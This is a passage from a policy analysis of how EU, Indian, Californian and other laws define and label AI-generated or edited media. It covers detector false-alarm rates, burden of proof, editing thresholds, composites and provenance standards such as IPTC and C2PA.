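In a hypothetical example, a platform receives a million uploads, of which 2 percent are synthetic. Its detector flags 90 percent of the synthetic uploads and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others.

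- Of the 20,000 synthetic files, it flags 18,000 and misses 2,000.
- Of the 980,000 genuine files, it flags 49,000.
- It has therefore flagged 67,000 files, and 49,000 of them, or 73 percent, are genuine.

In general, if p is the prevalence, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged files that are genuine is f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp]. The next table applies this formula to other cases, with the detection rate held at 90 percent.

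| Share of uploads that are synthetic | False-alarm rate 5% | False-alarm rate 1% | False-alarm rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 97% of flagged files are genuine | 85% | 36% |
| 2% | 73% | 35% | 5% |
| 20% | 18% | 4% | 0.4% |

Raising the detection rate hardly helps. If the software in the worked example caught every synthetic file, 71 percent of the files it flagged would still be genuine. Lowering the false alarm rate helps much more, so a vendor who advertises only that a product catches 90 percent of fakes has left out the more important number. A single accuracy figure is no more useful, because at 2 percent prevalence, software that never flagged anything would be right 98 percent of the time.

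As more uploaders declare or mark their synthetic files, a detector's flags on the remaining files become less reliable. Suppose uploaders declare three-quarters of the synthetic files in the example, and the detector checks only the undeclared files. Those include 5,000 synthetic files and the same 980,000 genuine ones. The detector now flags 4,500 synthetic files and 49,000 genuine ones, so 92 percent of its flags are wrong. China's order of checks has the same effect, because platforms look for traces only in files that have neither a mark nor a declaration. "Suspected" is therefore a fair description of a flagged file. India's requirement to label only confirmed items makes sense for the same reason, provided that platforms do not treat a flag as confirmation.

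A detector's flags are much more reliable when people have already picked out the suspicious files. If half of the videos that viewers report are synthetic, the same detector's flags are wrong only about 5 percent of the time. A detector can therefore be useful for sorting complaints even if it is unfit to scan every upload.

Software detects wholly generated files more easily than partly edited ones. In a photograph where AI has replaced one hand, nearly everything is genuine, and the software has only a small area to judge. An article in which a chatbot rewrote two paragraphs leaves even less to examine. Suppose that 2 percent of a million files are partly edited, and that a detector catches half of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the genuine files. It then misses 10,000 of the 20,000 edited files, and about half of the files it flags are genuine. A company could make its software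 more sensitive to small edits, but the software would then also flag more ordinary photographs, including those that the phone itself has sharpened or cleaned up. Tests on wholly generated images are therefore a poor guide to how well a detector handles the edits that are hardest to classify under legal definitions.

A second detector can help if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If two such detectors each have the rates in the worked example and the platform acts only when both flag a file, the share of flagged files that are genuine falls from 73 percent to 13 percent, but the share of synthetic files caught also falls, from 90 percent to 81 percent. Detectors trained on similar material are likely to make similar mistakes, however, and a second detector adds little if both misclassify files because of the same phone's noise reduction.

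### Who has to prove it

When the evidence doesn't show how a file was made, the side with the burden of proof loses. For these files, who bears that burden can matter more than how the law words its definition.

All four sets of rules broadly leave a file unlabelled unless there is some evidence that it is synthetic or altered. This takes little effort and spares honest photographers from having their work wrongly labelled. The drawback may grow as marking spreads, because viewers used to seeing labels on AI content could take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real.

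The reverse presumption would treat an unmarked file as synthetic until its owner showed otherwise. It would apply to the clip at the lectern, every recording from an older phone, and every recording whose maker turned provenance data off. Some people have good reasons to turn it off, since it can contain personal information. If 2 percent of unmarked files were synthetic, the presumption would be wrong for the other 98 percent. If 20 percent were synthetic, it would still be wrong for 80 percent.

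A more workable rule would shift the burden only once there is some evidence, and would require more evidence for more serious consequences. In the worked example, a flagged file has a 27 percent chance of being synthetic. That could justify asking the uploader for the clip's source or the original file. But it is well below "more likely than not", the usual standard in American civil cases, and could not support a criminal case on its own.

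It also makes sense to place the burden on whoever can get the evidence most easily, and a provider can look for its own mark far more easily than a victim can. California already requires each provider to offer a free tool that lets anyone check whether that provider's system created or altered a file, apart from minor changes such as cropping. The original statute called this an "AI detection tool". SB 1000 (text in CalMatters, 2026) renamed it a "disclosure verification tool", which is more accurate. A positive result largely settles which tool was used. A negative result is evidence about only one company's system, and even many negative results would not rule out a model on somebody's own computer.

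The uploader is another easily available source of evidence, which India uses through its declaration. A determined faker can lie in the declaration, but the lie creates a record of what the uploader told the platform, which could later help show that the deception was deliberate.

Courts are better placed than platforms to judge a recording because they have more time and can hear witnesses. In US federal courts, a party who offers a recording must produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what the party claims. Someone who was in the room can usually provide that evidence, whatever software has since processed the file. A platform could ask similar questions about the politician, such as whether other people filmed the speech, but none of the four sets of rules requires it to.

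A law can also avoid the question by covering both authentic and forged media. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does this for intimate images, so a moderator with 48 hours to act does not have to work out whether the image is real. This works because publishing either kind without consent wrongs the person shown. It would not work for the lectern clip, because a genuine video of a drunk politician is newsworthy.

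### Genuine recordings that people call fake

Rules that make it easier to act against a suspected fake also make it easier to get rid of an inconvenient recording. Legal scholars call the benefit dishonest people get from public doubt the "liar's dividend". A politician caught on tape can say that AI made the tape, and under an origin test that claim is about the recording's history, which viewers cannot check.

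Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a recording spread online in which a leading candidate seemed to boast that he had rigged the vote. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites it as a deepfake that influenced the election. The candidate lost, but that alone does not show that the recording was the reason. A candidate who really had said those things could have issued the same denial, and voters with only the audio would have had a few days to decide whom to believe.

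Detector errors make false denials more believable. In the worked example, the platform would attach a notice to 49,000 genuine files. If one of them showed an official taking a bribe, he could cite the notice in his defence. In China, the platform would also record its suspicion in the file's metadata, which could stay with the recording when people shared it elsewhere.

Short deadlines add to the danger. Hogan Lovells reports that India's 2026 amendments cut the time platforms have to act on a government or court order from 36 hours to three. Fast removal helps victims of actual deepfakes, since most of the damage may occur on the first day. But three hours is rarely enough to find a witness or a second recording. If a ministry claimed that a damaging video was a deepfake and ordered its removal, the platform would have strong reasons to take it down before verifying that. Publishing such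 orders with the evidence of forgery would at least let others check the claim afterwards.

Of these measures, only California's duty on camera makers helps people prove that a recording is genuine. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.3* covers cameras, phones and voice recorders that a manufacturer first produces for sale in the state from 1 January 2028. These devices must by default embed the maker's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date, as far as this is technically feasible and fits a widely adopted standard. Users can turn the feature off.

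Such a record would make it harder to claim that an image model made a real recording, but it would not show whether the scene was staged. A 2028 phone that filmed the lookalike would attach an accurate record to a video of an actor pretending to be drunk. But once most new phones add the data, a recording without it may look suspicious. A worker who films a safety violation on an old phone, or who switches the feature off for fear of being identified, would then be easier to accuse of forgery.

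## How much alteration makes a record synthetic

A file can be hard to classify even when its complete history is recorded. Suppose a phone took a photograph, software brightened it, and an AI tool then erased one object. Anyone applying the law must still decide whether those changes turned the recording into synthetic media.

Partial editing changes part of an existing recording, or one property of the whole such as its colour, and keeps the rest. Almost every newspaper photograph has been partially edited. A definition that covered any alteration would therefore include most photography, while one that covered only wholly generated files would exclude every forgery made by editing a real picture. Drafters have to set a threshold between these extremes, so they need a way to measure edits.

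### Extent, process and meaning

An edit can be judged by how much of the file it changed (its extent), the operation or tool that produced the change (its process), or whether a viewer would now believe something different about what the file shows (its effect on meaning). These measures often lead to different conclusions about whether a record is synthetic.

Suppose a tenant photographs a fire exit that the landlord has chained shut. The padlock and chain, at the right-hand edge of the picture, cover 240,000 of its 12 million pixels, or 2 percent. The landlord makes two edited copies with an AI tool. In one, he warms the colours, which shifts every pixel by about 10 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. In the other, he replaces the padlock and chain with plain door, which shifts those pixels by about 100 steps.

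| | Warmer colours | Erased padlock |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 12,000,000 (100%) | 240,000 (2%) |
| Average shift per changed pixel | 10 steps | 100 steps |
| Total shift | 120 million steps | 24 million steps |
| What the picture now shows | A locked fire exit | A usable fire exit |

By share of pixels, the harmless edit that warmed the colours is 50 times larger than the harmful one that erased the padlock. It is still five times larger after allowing for the size of each shift. Any limit low enough to cover the erased padlock would therefore also cover the warmer colours, and a limit of 5 percent would cover only the harmless copy.

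A small edit can also reverse the meaning of a statement in sound or text. Cutting the word "not" from a one-minute recording removes perhaps a fifth of a second, or 0.3 percent of its length. Deleting it from a 500-word article changes 0.2 percent of the words.

Process is easier to check because the software can record which tool the user ran. But the tool that erased the padlock also removes dust spots, and it does both by filling a patch with pixels estimated from the surroundings. A rule that covered the tool would cover every holiday photograph cleaned up with it.

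Of the three tests, only meaning gives the right answer for both copies of the fire exit photograph, but it is the hardest to apply. In an advertisement for the flat, removing the padlock might be tidying, though it is dishonest if the door is still locked. In a letter to the fire inspector, the padlock is the reason for sending the picture. The company that runs the editing tool sees the photograph and the request to remove something, but it does not know where the picture will be sent.

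### The two EU exceptions

The EU's duty to add a machine-readable mark has two exceptions for editing. One covers AI systems to the extent that they "perform an assistive function for standard editing". The other covers systems that do not substantially change "the input data provided by the deployer or the semantics thereof", where semantics means roughly what the content conveys. The Commission interprets both in points 89 to 92 of its July 2026 guidelines (European Commission, *Annex to the Communication to the Commission*, 2026). A further exception, for systems the law authorizes for detecting and prosecuting crime, applies regardless of how much they alter the content.

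Point 90 describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication or distribution without generating new content, for example through small improvements to grammar, quality or format. An edit goes beyond standard editing when the change is material and affects the content's "meaning, style or intent".

Under point 91, which covers the other exception, an alteration is substantial if the AI system has significantly manipulated the input data or its semantics. Deciding this requires a case-by-case assessment of the format, the type of media, the style and any change in meaning. Under point 92, if a system can make both large and small changes, as most image editors can, the exception applies to each output separately. The same tool must therefore mark a photograph if someone used it to erase a padlock, but not if they used it to remove a speck of dust.

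The European Commission sets no minimum share of AI-made material, so one altered patch or one generated paragraph can be enough for content to count. It describes the marking duty as concerned with the content's artificial origin, but the exceptions also depend on meaning, which the provider has to guess.

A provider could avoid guessing by marking every output, and nothing in points 89 to 92 forbids this. However, the guidelines also require marking to be reliable, meaning that it accurately distinguishes AI-generated or manipulated content from other content. Marking every spell-checked letter would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

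The second exception is also awkward because, under point 91, manipulating either the data or the semantics is enough to make an alteration substantial. The warmer copy of the fire exit has new values in every pixel, so on a literal reading the system has significantly altered the data, even though the image still shows a locked door. Yet in its examples the Commission treats ordinary colour adjustments as exempt, which in practice gives semantics more weight than the wording of the test does.

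### From the May draft to the July text

The European Commission knew early on that the boundary was unclear. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organization that works with video, posted a consultation form for submitting examples of systems whose status was in doubt, with standard editing as one area to cover. The Commission published its *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026) on 8 May 2026 and took comments until 3 June. Covington (2026), a law firm, wrote that the draft would require marks on AI translations and colourized black-and-white images.

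The European Commission's (2026) consultation draft listed translations and colourizing among the "semantic changes that require marking". By 20 July both had moved to the list of exempt edits, along with two other kinds of edit that Covington did not single out. Covington's summary therefore describes the draft accurately but is out of date as a guide to compliance.

| Edit made with AI | May draft | July text |
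|---|---|---|
| Translating text | Mark | Exempt |
| Turning black and white into colour | Mark | Exempt |
| Deleting or obscuring a background | Mark | Exempt |
| Blurring or pixelating faces | Mark | Exempt |
| Removing an object | Mark | Mark if it changes meaning and substance |
| Extreme changes to light, colour or contrast | Mark | Mark if they change the meaning, intent and messaging |
| Making a composite | Mark | Mark if it modifies how people, objects, events or facts appear |
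| Summarizing text | Mark | Mark |
| Altering body shape or skin colour | Mark | Mark |
| Rewriting text beyond minor polishing | Not listed | Mark if style, structure and meaning change |
| Filling in pixels to fit a new picture shape | Not listed | Exempt |

The general test in points 84 to 86 of the draft is almost word for word the same as in points 90 to 92 of the final text, yet the European Commission reached opposite results on four common kinds of edit in ten weeks. Since the test supports either answer, the lists of examples mostly decide these cases.

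Some of the changes between the draft and the July text shift the test from how much is altered to whether the meaning changes. A translation replaces every word but tries to keep the sense, and colourizing changes every pixel but keeps the scene, so both are extensive edits that usually change the meaning little. The draft required a mark for removing objects or changing contrast, while the July text requires one only when the edit changes the meaning. In May, the Commission gave turning a grey sky blue as an example of an extreme change. That example was gone by July, so an estate agent with a gloomy photograph would have to ask whether a blue sky changes what the picture conveys.

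Deleting a background or blurring a face doesn't fit this pattern, because both remove information. The European Commission reports that comments on the draft informed the final text, but it does not explain individual changes. Privacy is a plausible reason for exempting blurred faces, since a newspaper that hides a child's identity should not have to present the photograph as manipulated. The number of translations is a plausible reason for exempting them. The EU has 24 official languages, and marking every machine-translated web page would do little to help readers recognize deception.

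The guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, although the consultation arguably did its job by correcting the draft. The Court could still read the two exceptions as the Commission read them in May, so a translation service that stops marking its output is relying on a recent interpretation.

After the July step, the guidelines still had to be formally adopted. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), that would happen only when all language versions were ready, and the guidelines would apply only from then. The marking duty began on 2 August, so providers at first had to work from guidance that was not yet formally in force.

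The adopted version of the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) appears to keep the same examples, though the available evidence does not confirm this line by line. The guidelines' web page, last updated on 5 November, offers 23 language versions, still gives 20 July as the publication date and mentions no revision. The July step had also approved the content, and translation was the stated reason for the delay. A provider relying on a single example should check it against the adopted text in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

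### Edits that fit both lists

The July lists look clear when read one at a time. Side by side, several entries cover the same edit and give opposite answers.

| Exempt | Must carry a mark | An edit that fits both |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting or obscuring a background | Removing objects or persons in a way that changes the meaning | Deleting the empty seats behind a speaker |
| Blurring or pixelating a face | Substantial facial modification | Blurring a minister at a private dinner |
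| Turning black and white into colour | Altering a person's skin colour | Colouring an old portrait |
| Lightening or darkening | Extreme darkening that changes the message | A darkened police photograph |
| Filling pixels to fit a new shape | Inserting objects that change the meaning | A widened photograph with an invented exit at its edge |
| Assistive voices for people with disabilities | Realistic speech in a specific person's voice | A patient speaking through a clone of her own lost voice |

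Background edits are the hardest to classify. Suppose a politician addresses a hall that is three-quarters empty, and her staff use an AI tool to delete everything behind her. One entry exempts this edit. Under the other, the tool has removed objects and people in a way that changes what the picture conveys about her popularity. The sensible reading is that the exempt entry describes the usual case, such as a product photograph, and that the general test in point 91 overrides it, so the picture needs a mark.

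The company that supplies the tool probably won't apply the sensible reading, because it cannot tell a hall from a shop display with much confidence when someone uses its background-removal button. It can also rely on a Commission example that has no conditions attached, so its easiest course is to leave everything the button produces unmarked.

The politician's staff might still owe a visible label if the result is a deep fake. In the May draft, the European Commission thought that substantively editing the background of a news photograph with AI would probably damage the photograph's authenticity and truthfulness. If that reasoning still holds, a newspaper might have to label a picture that its editing software did not have to mark, which reverses the usual relation between the two duties.

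Colouring a grey portrait always means assigning the sitter a skin colour, because many different colours become the same grey. Software that turns a colour picture grey commonly uses the formula 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, where R, G and B are the amounts of red, green and blue. With this formula, a reddish-brown skin tone with the values 169, 110 and 80 and a greyer tone with the values 141, 120 and 100 both become grey 124. Colourizing software has to select one of the possible colours, and the portrait carries no mark showing that the colour is a guess. The entry on skin colour presumably concerns changing a colour that is already there, but colourizing can mislead a viewer just as easily.

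A famous example of darkening dates from June 1994, when *Time* magazine ran a darkened version of O. J. Simpson's police photograph on its cover, while *Newsweek* used the photograph unaltered. Critics accused *Time* of making a Black defendant look more sinister. The darkening removed nothing from the picture and left the outline of the face unchanged. If an AI system had done it today, its provider would have to decide whether the change was ordinary or "extreme", and whether it altered the picture's message. Reasonable people disagreed at the time about whether the message had changed.

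The European Commission exempts pixel filling that changes a picture's shape, although it defines standard editing as not generating new content. Converting the tenant's photograph from 4:3 to the 16:9 shape of a television screen, without cropping, adds about 1,333 columns of pixels. These 4 million pixels make up 25 percent of the widened picture, and the camera recorded none of them. The exemption makes more sense under the other exception, for edits that do not substantially alter the original, because a photograph of a wall changes little when more wall is added. That reasoning is weaker when the filled area contains a door.

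Only text translations are exempt. AI-written English subtitles on a Portuguese speech need no mark, but dubbing the same English words in a clone of the speaker's voice counts as "synthesis of realistic speech in a specific person's voice" and needs one. I think the difference is defensible, since the dub seems to show the speaker talking in English. But a subtitle that drops the word "not" would do more damage than an accurate dub, and the entry on translations does not require them to be accurate.

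The assistive voice is the easiest of these conflicts to settle, because the European Commission exempts the technology on the grounds that it transforms a person's authentic input without altering its meaning. A cloned voice is exempt when the patient supplies the words, but would need a mark if somebody else did. Basing the rule on who is speaking works better than basing it on the sound.

### India's filters and California's minor modifications

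India reached a similar exception from the opposite starting point. In October 2025, its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published draft rules on synthetically generated information. They covered information "artificially or algorithmically created, generated, modified or altered using a computer resource" in a way that "reasonably appears to be authentic or true".

The Indian draft's wording covered almost any edited photograph. Someone who warms the colours of a holiday photograph with a phone filter has modified it using a computer resource, and the photograph still appears authentic because it is. The EU and California definitions require a *false* appearance of authenticity, but the Indian draft did not, so a genuine photograph met its test more easily than an unconvincing fake.

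The proposed labelling rule made the definition's breadth a bigger problem. A visible label had to cover at least 10 percent of the display, and a label on an audio recording had to take up the first 10 percent. Someone who had only warmed the colours of the tenant's photograph would have had to add a label of 1.2 million pixels, five times the area of the padlock the landlord erased.

Digital rights groups and technology companies objected. Critics pointed out that filters, colour correction and compression were all modifications by computer, and companies complained that the size requirement was rigid and would spoil ordinary posts. The ministry conceded both points in its final rules, issued in February 2026, which dropped the 10 percent figure and narrowed the definition to realistic depictions of individuals and events.

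It also added exclusions. One covers "routine or good-faith" editing such as formatting, colour adjustment, noise reduction and compression, provided that it does not materially alter or misrepresent the substance, context or meaning. Another covers preparing ordinary documents and training materials, as long as this does not produce a false record. A third covers translation and improvements to accessibility, clarity or searchability, if they leave every material part unchanged. India exempted such translation three months before the Commission proposed marking translation.

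"Context" is a useful addition. Deleting the empty hall leaves the politician and her words untouched but removes the context, so the Indian exclusion would not protect that edit. "Good faith" adds much less, because an edit must already leave the meaning intact to qualify, and it is hard to imagine a malicious edit that misrepresents nothing. If the phrase does have any effect, it makes the exclusion depend on the editor's state of mind, which a platform checking an upload cannot see.

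The narrower definition may also miss serious alterations. The tenant's photograph shows a door and no people. A door is not an individual, and it is doubtful that a locked door is an event, so the final rules may not cover the copy without the padlock, even though the edit reverses the meaning of the picture. The October draft would have covered that copy, but it would also have covered every use of a filter.

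California's election law AB 2839 excluded media containing "only minor modifications" that do not significantly change the "perceived contents or meaning". Its examples were changes to brightness or contrast and the removal of background noise. Because the test is what a viewer perceives, the number of altered pixels does not matter.

Even a short list of permitted edits can mislead. An audio engineer would call a crowd's booing behind a campaign speech background noise, but removing it makes the speech seem to have gone well. The general wording of AB 2839 would probably have prevented a campaign from using the law's noise-removal example to justify that edit. The Commission's July text addresses the problem directly by exempting noise removal only where it leaves meaning and substance unchanged.

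| | EU marking duty | India, February 2026 | California AB 2839 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for an exempt edit | No material change to meaning, style or intent | No material change to substance, context or meaning | No significant change to perceived contents or meaning |
| Who applies it first | The AI provider, for each output | The uploader and the platform | A court, after publication |
| Warmer colours | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
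| Erased padlock | Needs a mark | Perhaps outside the definition | Not exempt |

California could use the vaguest wording because a court had time to apply it, with witnesses and perhaps the original file. Under EU law, software must settle a very similar question in the second before it delivers the picture.

### Many small edits

Each of these tests compares a file before and after an edit. Someone can therefore make a long series of edits, each under the threshold, and finish with a picture that the threshold should have covered.

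The landlord can remove the padlock from the photograph in two edits. The padlock is within 400 pixels of the right-hand edge, so he first crops 400 columns off that side, which is a tenth of the picture and arguably "minor cropping". The photograph now shows most of a door, and nobody can tell from it whether the exit is locked. He then asks an AI tool to restore the original shape. Because the padlock is no longer in the image, the tool fills the missing tenth with plain door. The European Commission exempts pixel filling for aspect ratio, and the crop needed no AI. If he had erased the padlock in one step, the picture would have needed a mark.

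A longer series of edits can replace the subject altogether. Suppose a user retouches a portrait in steps, and each step blends the face 5 percent of the way towards somebody else's, which is too small a change to notice. The share of the original face that remains after n steps is 0.95 to the power n, or 36 percent after 20 steps, 8 percent after 50 and 1 percent after 90.

With text this can happen without any bad intention. A student asks a chatbot to polish a 40-sentence essay one sentence at a time. Each edit is plausibly "minor stylistic polishing", but by the end the chatbot has rewritten the essay, which would have needed a mark if the student had asked for it in one request.

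One reply is to set a limit on the total alteration to each file, so that small edits add up until they cross it. This brings back extent as the measure, with the same faults, because warming the colours would reach the limit at once and erasing a padlock would barely count towards it. Limiting the total change in meaning doesn't work either, because the effects of separate edits on meaning don't simply add up. The crop removes information without adding anything false, and the filling is harmless on most photographs, but together they create a falsehood.

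Another option is to abolish the exceptions and mark every AI edit. No series of steps could then escape marking, but the mark would no longer be informative. If 95 of every 100 photographs were marked, and one of those had been edited to remove a padlock, checking for marks would only narrow the search from 100 pictures to 95. Keeping a list of edits in the provenance data would be better, since an inspector could read "cropped, then extended by AI" and become suspicious. But the EU does not require that history, files often lose it in transit, and most viewers would not read it.

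Judging only the finished work avoids having to assess each edit separately. California's wording comes close to this approach because it exempts media that contains "only" minor modifications, so a court could consider all the changes together. It can do so only if somebody still has the original. Otherwise, the court has to judge whether the final picture is false, which is a question about deception rather than the amount of alteration.

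The most workable reply for a provider is to compare each result with the file the person first uploaded instead of with the previous version. The AI Act refers to "the input data provided by the deployer", and when somebody edits one picture through a dozen requests, that phrase can reasonably mean the first upload. The blended portrait would then trigger a mark well before the 90th step, and the polished essay before the 40th sentence. This change needs no new legislation, only a sentence in the guidelines, which points 89 to 92 do not contain.

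The comparison fails when the editing is spread across several services. If the landlord crops the picture on his phone before uploading it, the first file the AI service receives already lacks the padlock. Software that looks for traces of editing would be little help, since it does worst on small changes. Provenance data from the phone could reveal the crop if the data survived, and the tenant could produce the original if she kept it.

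## Composites and works of mixed origin

Comparing an edited picture with the first upload helps only when there was a single first upload, and a composite has several. For example, a campaign video that combines a real speech, a generated crowd and a cloned voice has no single original. Anyone applying a definition to the video must first decide whether to apply it to the whole or to each part.

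A law can apply its definition of synthetic media to the whole file, so that a single AI-made part makes the entire video synthetic. It can also apply the definition to each part, so that an AI-made voice counts as synthetic but the speech it delivers does not. A third option is to define synthetic media by the impression the finished work gives a viewer, so that the origin of the parts matters only if together they mislead.

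Under EU law, the provider's hidden mark applies to the file, and a single AI-made part can trigger it. The deployer's visible label depends on the impression the content gives, and the European Commission's guidelines tell deployers to judge the content "as a whole". The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which independent experts drafted for the AI Act, lets publishers label only the AI-written part of a text.

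### One candidate, four misleading videos

Suppose four videos of the same candidate appear two weeks before an election.

- An editor has joined two genuine clips. A reporter asks whether she took money from a property developer, and she replies, "Yes, and I'm proud of it." She was really answering a question about coaching a youth football team.
- She gives a real speech in a hall that was three-quarters empty, and her staff have used an image model to fill the seats.
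- Genuine footage shows her from behind at a lectern, while a cloned voice announces that she is leaving the race.
- Genuine, unedited footage shows her stumbling a month after knee surgery. The caption beside it reads "Drunk again last night".

The table shows which definitions cover each video, assuming that the editor of the first used ordinary software and that the law's other conditions, such as timing and intent, are met.

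| Definition | Joined clips | Filled hall | Cloned voice | False caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, deep fake | No | Probably | Yes | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
| California AB 2839 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| India, 2026 rules | Probably | Probably | Yes | No |
| Texas election law, 2019 | Probably | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Minnesota election law | Unclear | Probably not | Yes | No |

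The Texas and Minnesota definitions probably don't cover the filled hall, because they depend on what the candidate appears to say or do, and she did give the speech. The Texas definition covers the cloned voice only because genuine pictures accompany it.

Joined clips of a person speaking are the best argument against judging parts separately. Every frame came from a camera and every word is the speaker's, so an examiner who checked each part alone would find nothing false, even if the edit misrepresents what the speaker said. For intimate images, the TAKE IT DOWN Act avoids this problem by testing the picture as a whole, so a face from one genuine photograph placed on a body from another is a forgery.

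The EU's position would be less clear if an AI system had joined the clips. The editor might tell an AI tool to make it look as if the candidate confessed, and the tool might select and order genuine footage without changing a frame. The Commission's guidelines exempt a system from the marking duty if it "merely" arranges existing content. They also require a mark on composite video clips that change how people, events or facts appear. The second passage fits better, since the examples in the first are playlists and recommendation feeds. But a provider could reasonably reply that its tool had not manipulated any content.

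When a video has sound, the Commission wants marks on both the pictures and the audio. The company behind the voice generator can mark the cloned voice, but the campaign may then lay it over the footage in an ordinary editing program, whose maker has no marking duty. A watermark in the sound may survive this, but metadata attached to the audio file often won't. The first draft of the code addressed part of the problem by suggesting, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, that people should be able to detect the marks even when only the sound or only the picture had changed.

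### Generated backgrounds

The most common of these composites in advertising and film shows a real subject in front of an invented scene, and the Commission gives several examples.

| Composite | Deep fake? |
|---|---|
| Two real footballers in front of a building that resembles a stadium, in an image manipulated with AI | Yes |
| Real actors in a film, in front of a generated prairie or ancient city | No |
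| A science presenter in front of an AI-altered animation of retreating glaciers | No |
| A real car in front of a generated landscape in an advertisement | No, if the advertisement is unlikely to mislead people about the car |

The Commission doesn't explain the footballers example, but the picture could easily suggest a meeting or a transfer that never happened. Film audiences expect invented scenery, so the prairie doesn't mislead them. People who see the car advertisement want to know about the car.

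The condition on the car advertisement matters because a background can affect what viewers believe about a product. If a small city car appears on a generated suburban street, the street is only decoration. If the same car appears halfway up a generated mountain track, it looks capable of climbing one. Because the Commission's condition covers the product's "characteristics and use", the advertiser would then need a label, even though the AI system did not alter the car.

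Even the harmless version probably needs the provider's hidden mark, because inventing a street goes beyond standard editing.

News photographs get stricter treatment. The July guidelines keep the May draft's warning about substantial AI editing of their backgrounds, except for edits within standard editorial practice. Removing a passer-by would usually be too minor to count as substantial, but filling a hall with supporters would not. The stricter treatment is sensible because readers of a news report rely on the surroundings as well as the subject.

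Judging a work by its whole impression works less well once someone takes it out of its setting. For example, a film might show an AI-generated flood in a real town, behind real actors. Cinema audiences know it is fiction, but if a stranger cuts out ten seconds and posts them as news, the same pictures become deceptive. The Commission doesn't expect deployers to plan for audiences beyond those they can reasonably foresee. The studio has done nothing wrong and the stranger may have used no AI, so probably nobody has to label the clip under the AI Act.

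### Genuine footage with a false caption

No definition in the first table covers the video of the stumbling candidate, because nobody generated or altered the footage and the lie is in the accompanying post.

The Commission's factors for assessing deep fakes include the environment in which people see the content and the message it may convey. A caption can therefore help make an AI-generated picture a deep fake, since "last night's rally" leads people to expect the truth and "a scene from our new game" does not. A genuine recording is not a deep fake, however misleading its caption.

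Using a chatbot to write the caption changes little. The Commission exempts image captions from the marking duty. The AI Act's separate rule on published text about matters of public interest might still require a visible label, unless someone had reviewed the text and held editorial responsibility for it. That review must include fact-checking, so a campaign worker who had asked for the lie would probably not qualify for the exception. The label would disclose that AI wrote "Drunk again last night", but readers might still believe it.

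Placing the caption inside the picture could make a difference in India and California, whose definitions cover digital modification of any kind. Typing the words across the video modifies the file, unlike typing them in the box underneath. It is doubtful that courts would accept that argument, because the footage still shows a real event, but a definition that applies to files makes it possible.

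A law that covered any media presented in a false context could close the gap, but it would also cover nearly every false statement about a picture. A newspaper that misdated an archive photograph would count as a publisher of synthetic media. Defamation law suits the case of the stumbling candidate better. For advertisements, the EU already prohibits misleading commercial practices, whatever tool the advertiser used.

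Provenance data could help here, because a camera's record of the date would show that the candidate stumbled long before "last night". Finding only that the footage contains no AI could make things worse, since viewers might take that as support for the caption. The human rights group WITNESS (2025), commenting on India's draft rules, makes a related objection to the division into "AI" and "not AI", saying that it encourages people to sort media into real and unreal. WITNESS would prefer people to know how content was made or changed.

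### Source types for mixed files

Newsrooms and picture agencies also need to describe mixed files. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, maintains a list of short codes called Digital Source Type. Software can write these codes into a file to record what kind of media it contains. IPTC considered extending the list to distinguish raw recordings from collages of existing photographs and from mixtures of captured and synthetic material.

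Four values deal with composites, and IPTC (2024) defines them as follows.

| Value | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Composite of captured elements | Several elements, all captured from real life | The joined clips |
| Composite including generative AI elements | Several elements, at least one of them generative AI | The cloned voice over real footage |
| Edited using Generative AI | Augmentation, correction or enhancement with a generative model | The filled hall |
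| Composite of elements | Several elements, any of which may or may not be generative AI | Any of these three |

The falsely captioned video would have the value for an ordinary camera recording, which is accurate.

The third value has changed meaning. According to IPTC's *New digital source type term added to support inpainting*, the existing term for synthetic composites was not specific enough for inpainting, in which a model fills an area inside a picture, or outpainting, in which it extends the picture beyond its edges. IPTC therefore added a value in July 2023, which its *Composite with trained algorithmic media* (2023) defined as combining AI output with other media. By September 2024 the value was named "Edited using Generative AI" and covered corrections and enhancements. It now described the process rather than the result, so removing a speck of dust easily fits the definition.

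Software can store these values in ordinary metadata or in a manifest, a signed provenance record defined by the technical standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A manifest can list the separate files that went into a composite and the edits that joined them. The signature makes later tampering detectable. The EU code calls for signed, time-stamped metadata from providers, and IPTC's *EU AI transparency code of practice June 2026* (2026) argues that only C2PA's technology meets that description. Google Search could read the value for AI composites by July 2024, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Extracts Composite Images With Trained Algorithmic Media Types* (2024).

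A law could usefully borrow the idea of recording separate parts without deciding whether they deceive anyone. Software that joins two clips can record the join without any information about what the candidate was asked. WITNESS (2026) wanted the EU code to require information on tools, models, operations and their sequence, while protecting data that could identify people. In the final code, Bontcheva and colleagues only encourage providers to record the type of operation, such as removing an object. They also recommend combining several operations in one marker. That saves space, but if the marker left out the order, an inspector could not tell that the landlord had cropped the padlock out before extending the door.

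IPTC's list would need some changes before a legislature could rely on it. "Composite of elements" is accurate for nearly any mixture, so a person who wanted to conceal the cloned voice could choose it without lying. A law could forbid the vague value when the maker knows a more exact one. The web vocabulary *IPTCDigitalSourceEnumeration*, which reuses the list, doesn't define its values as mutually exclusive, so the same file might carry several. The list also doesn't measure the importance of a change, so the erased padlock and the erased speck of dust have the same source type.

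### Meta's "Made with AI" label

In May 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began labeling posts "Made with AI", relying partly on metadata that other companies' software had written into the files.

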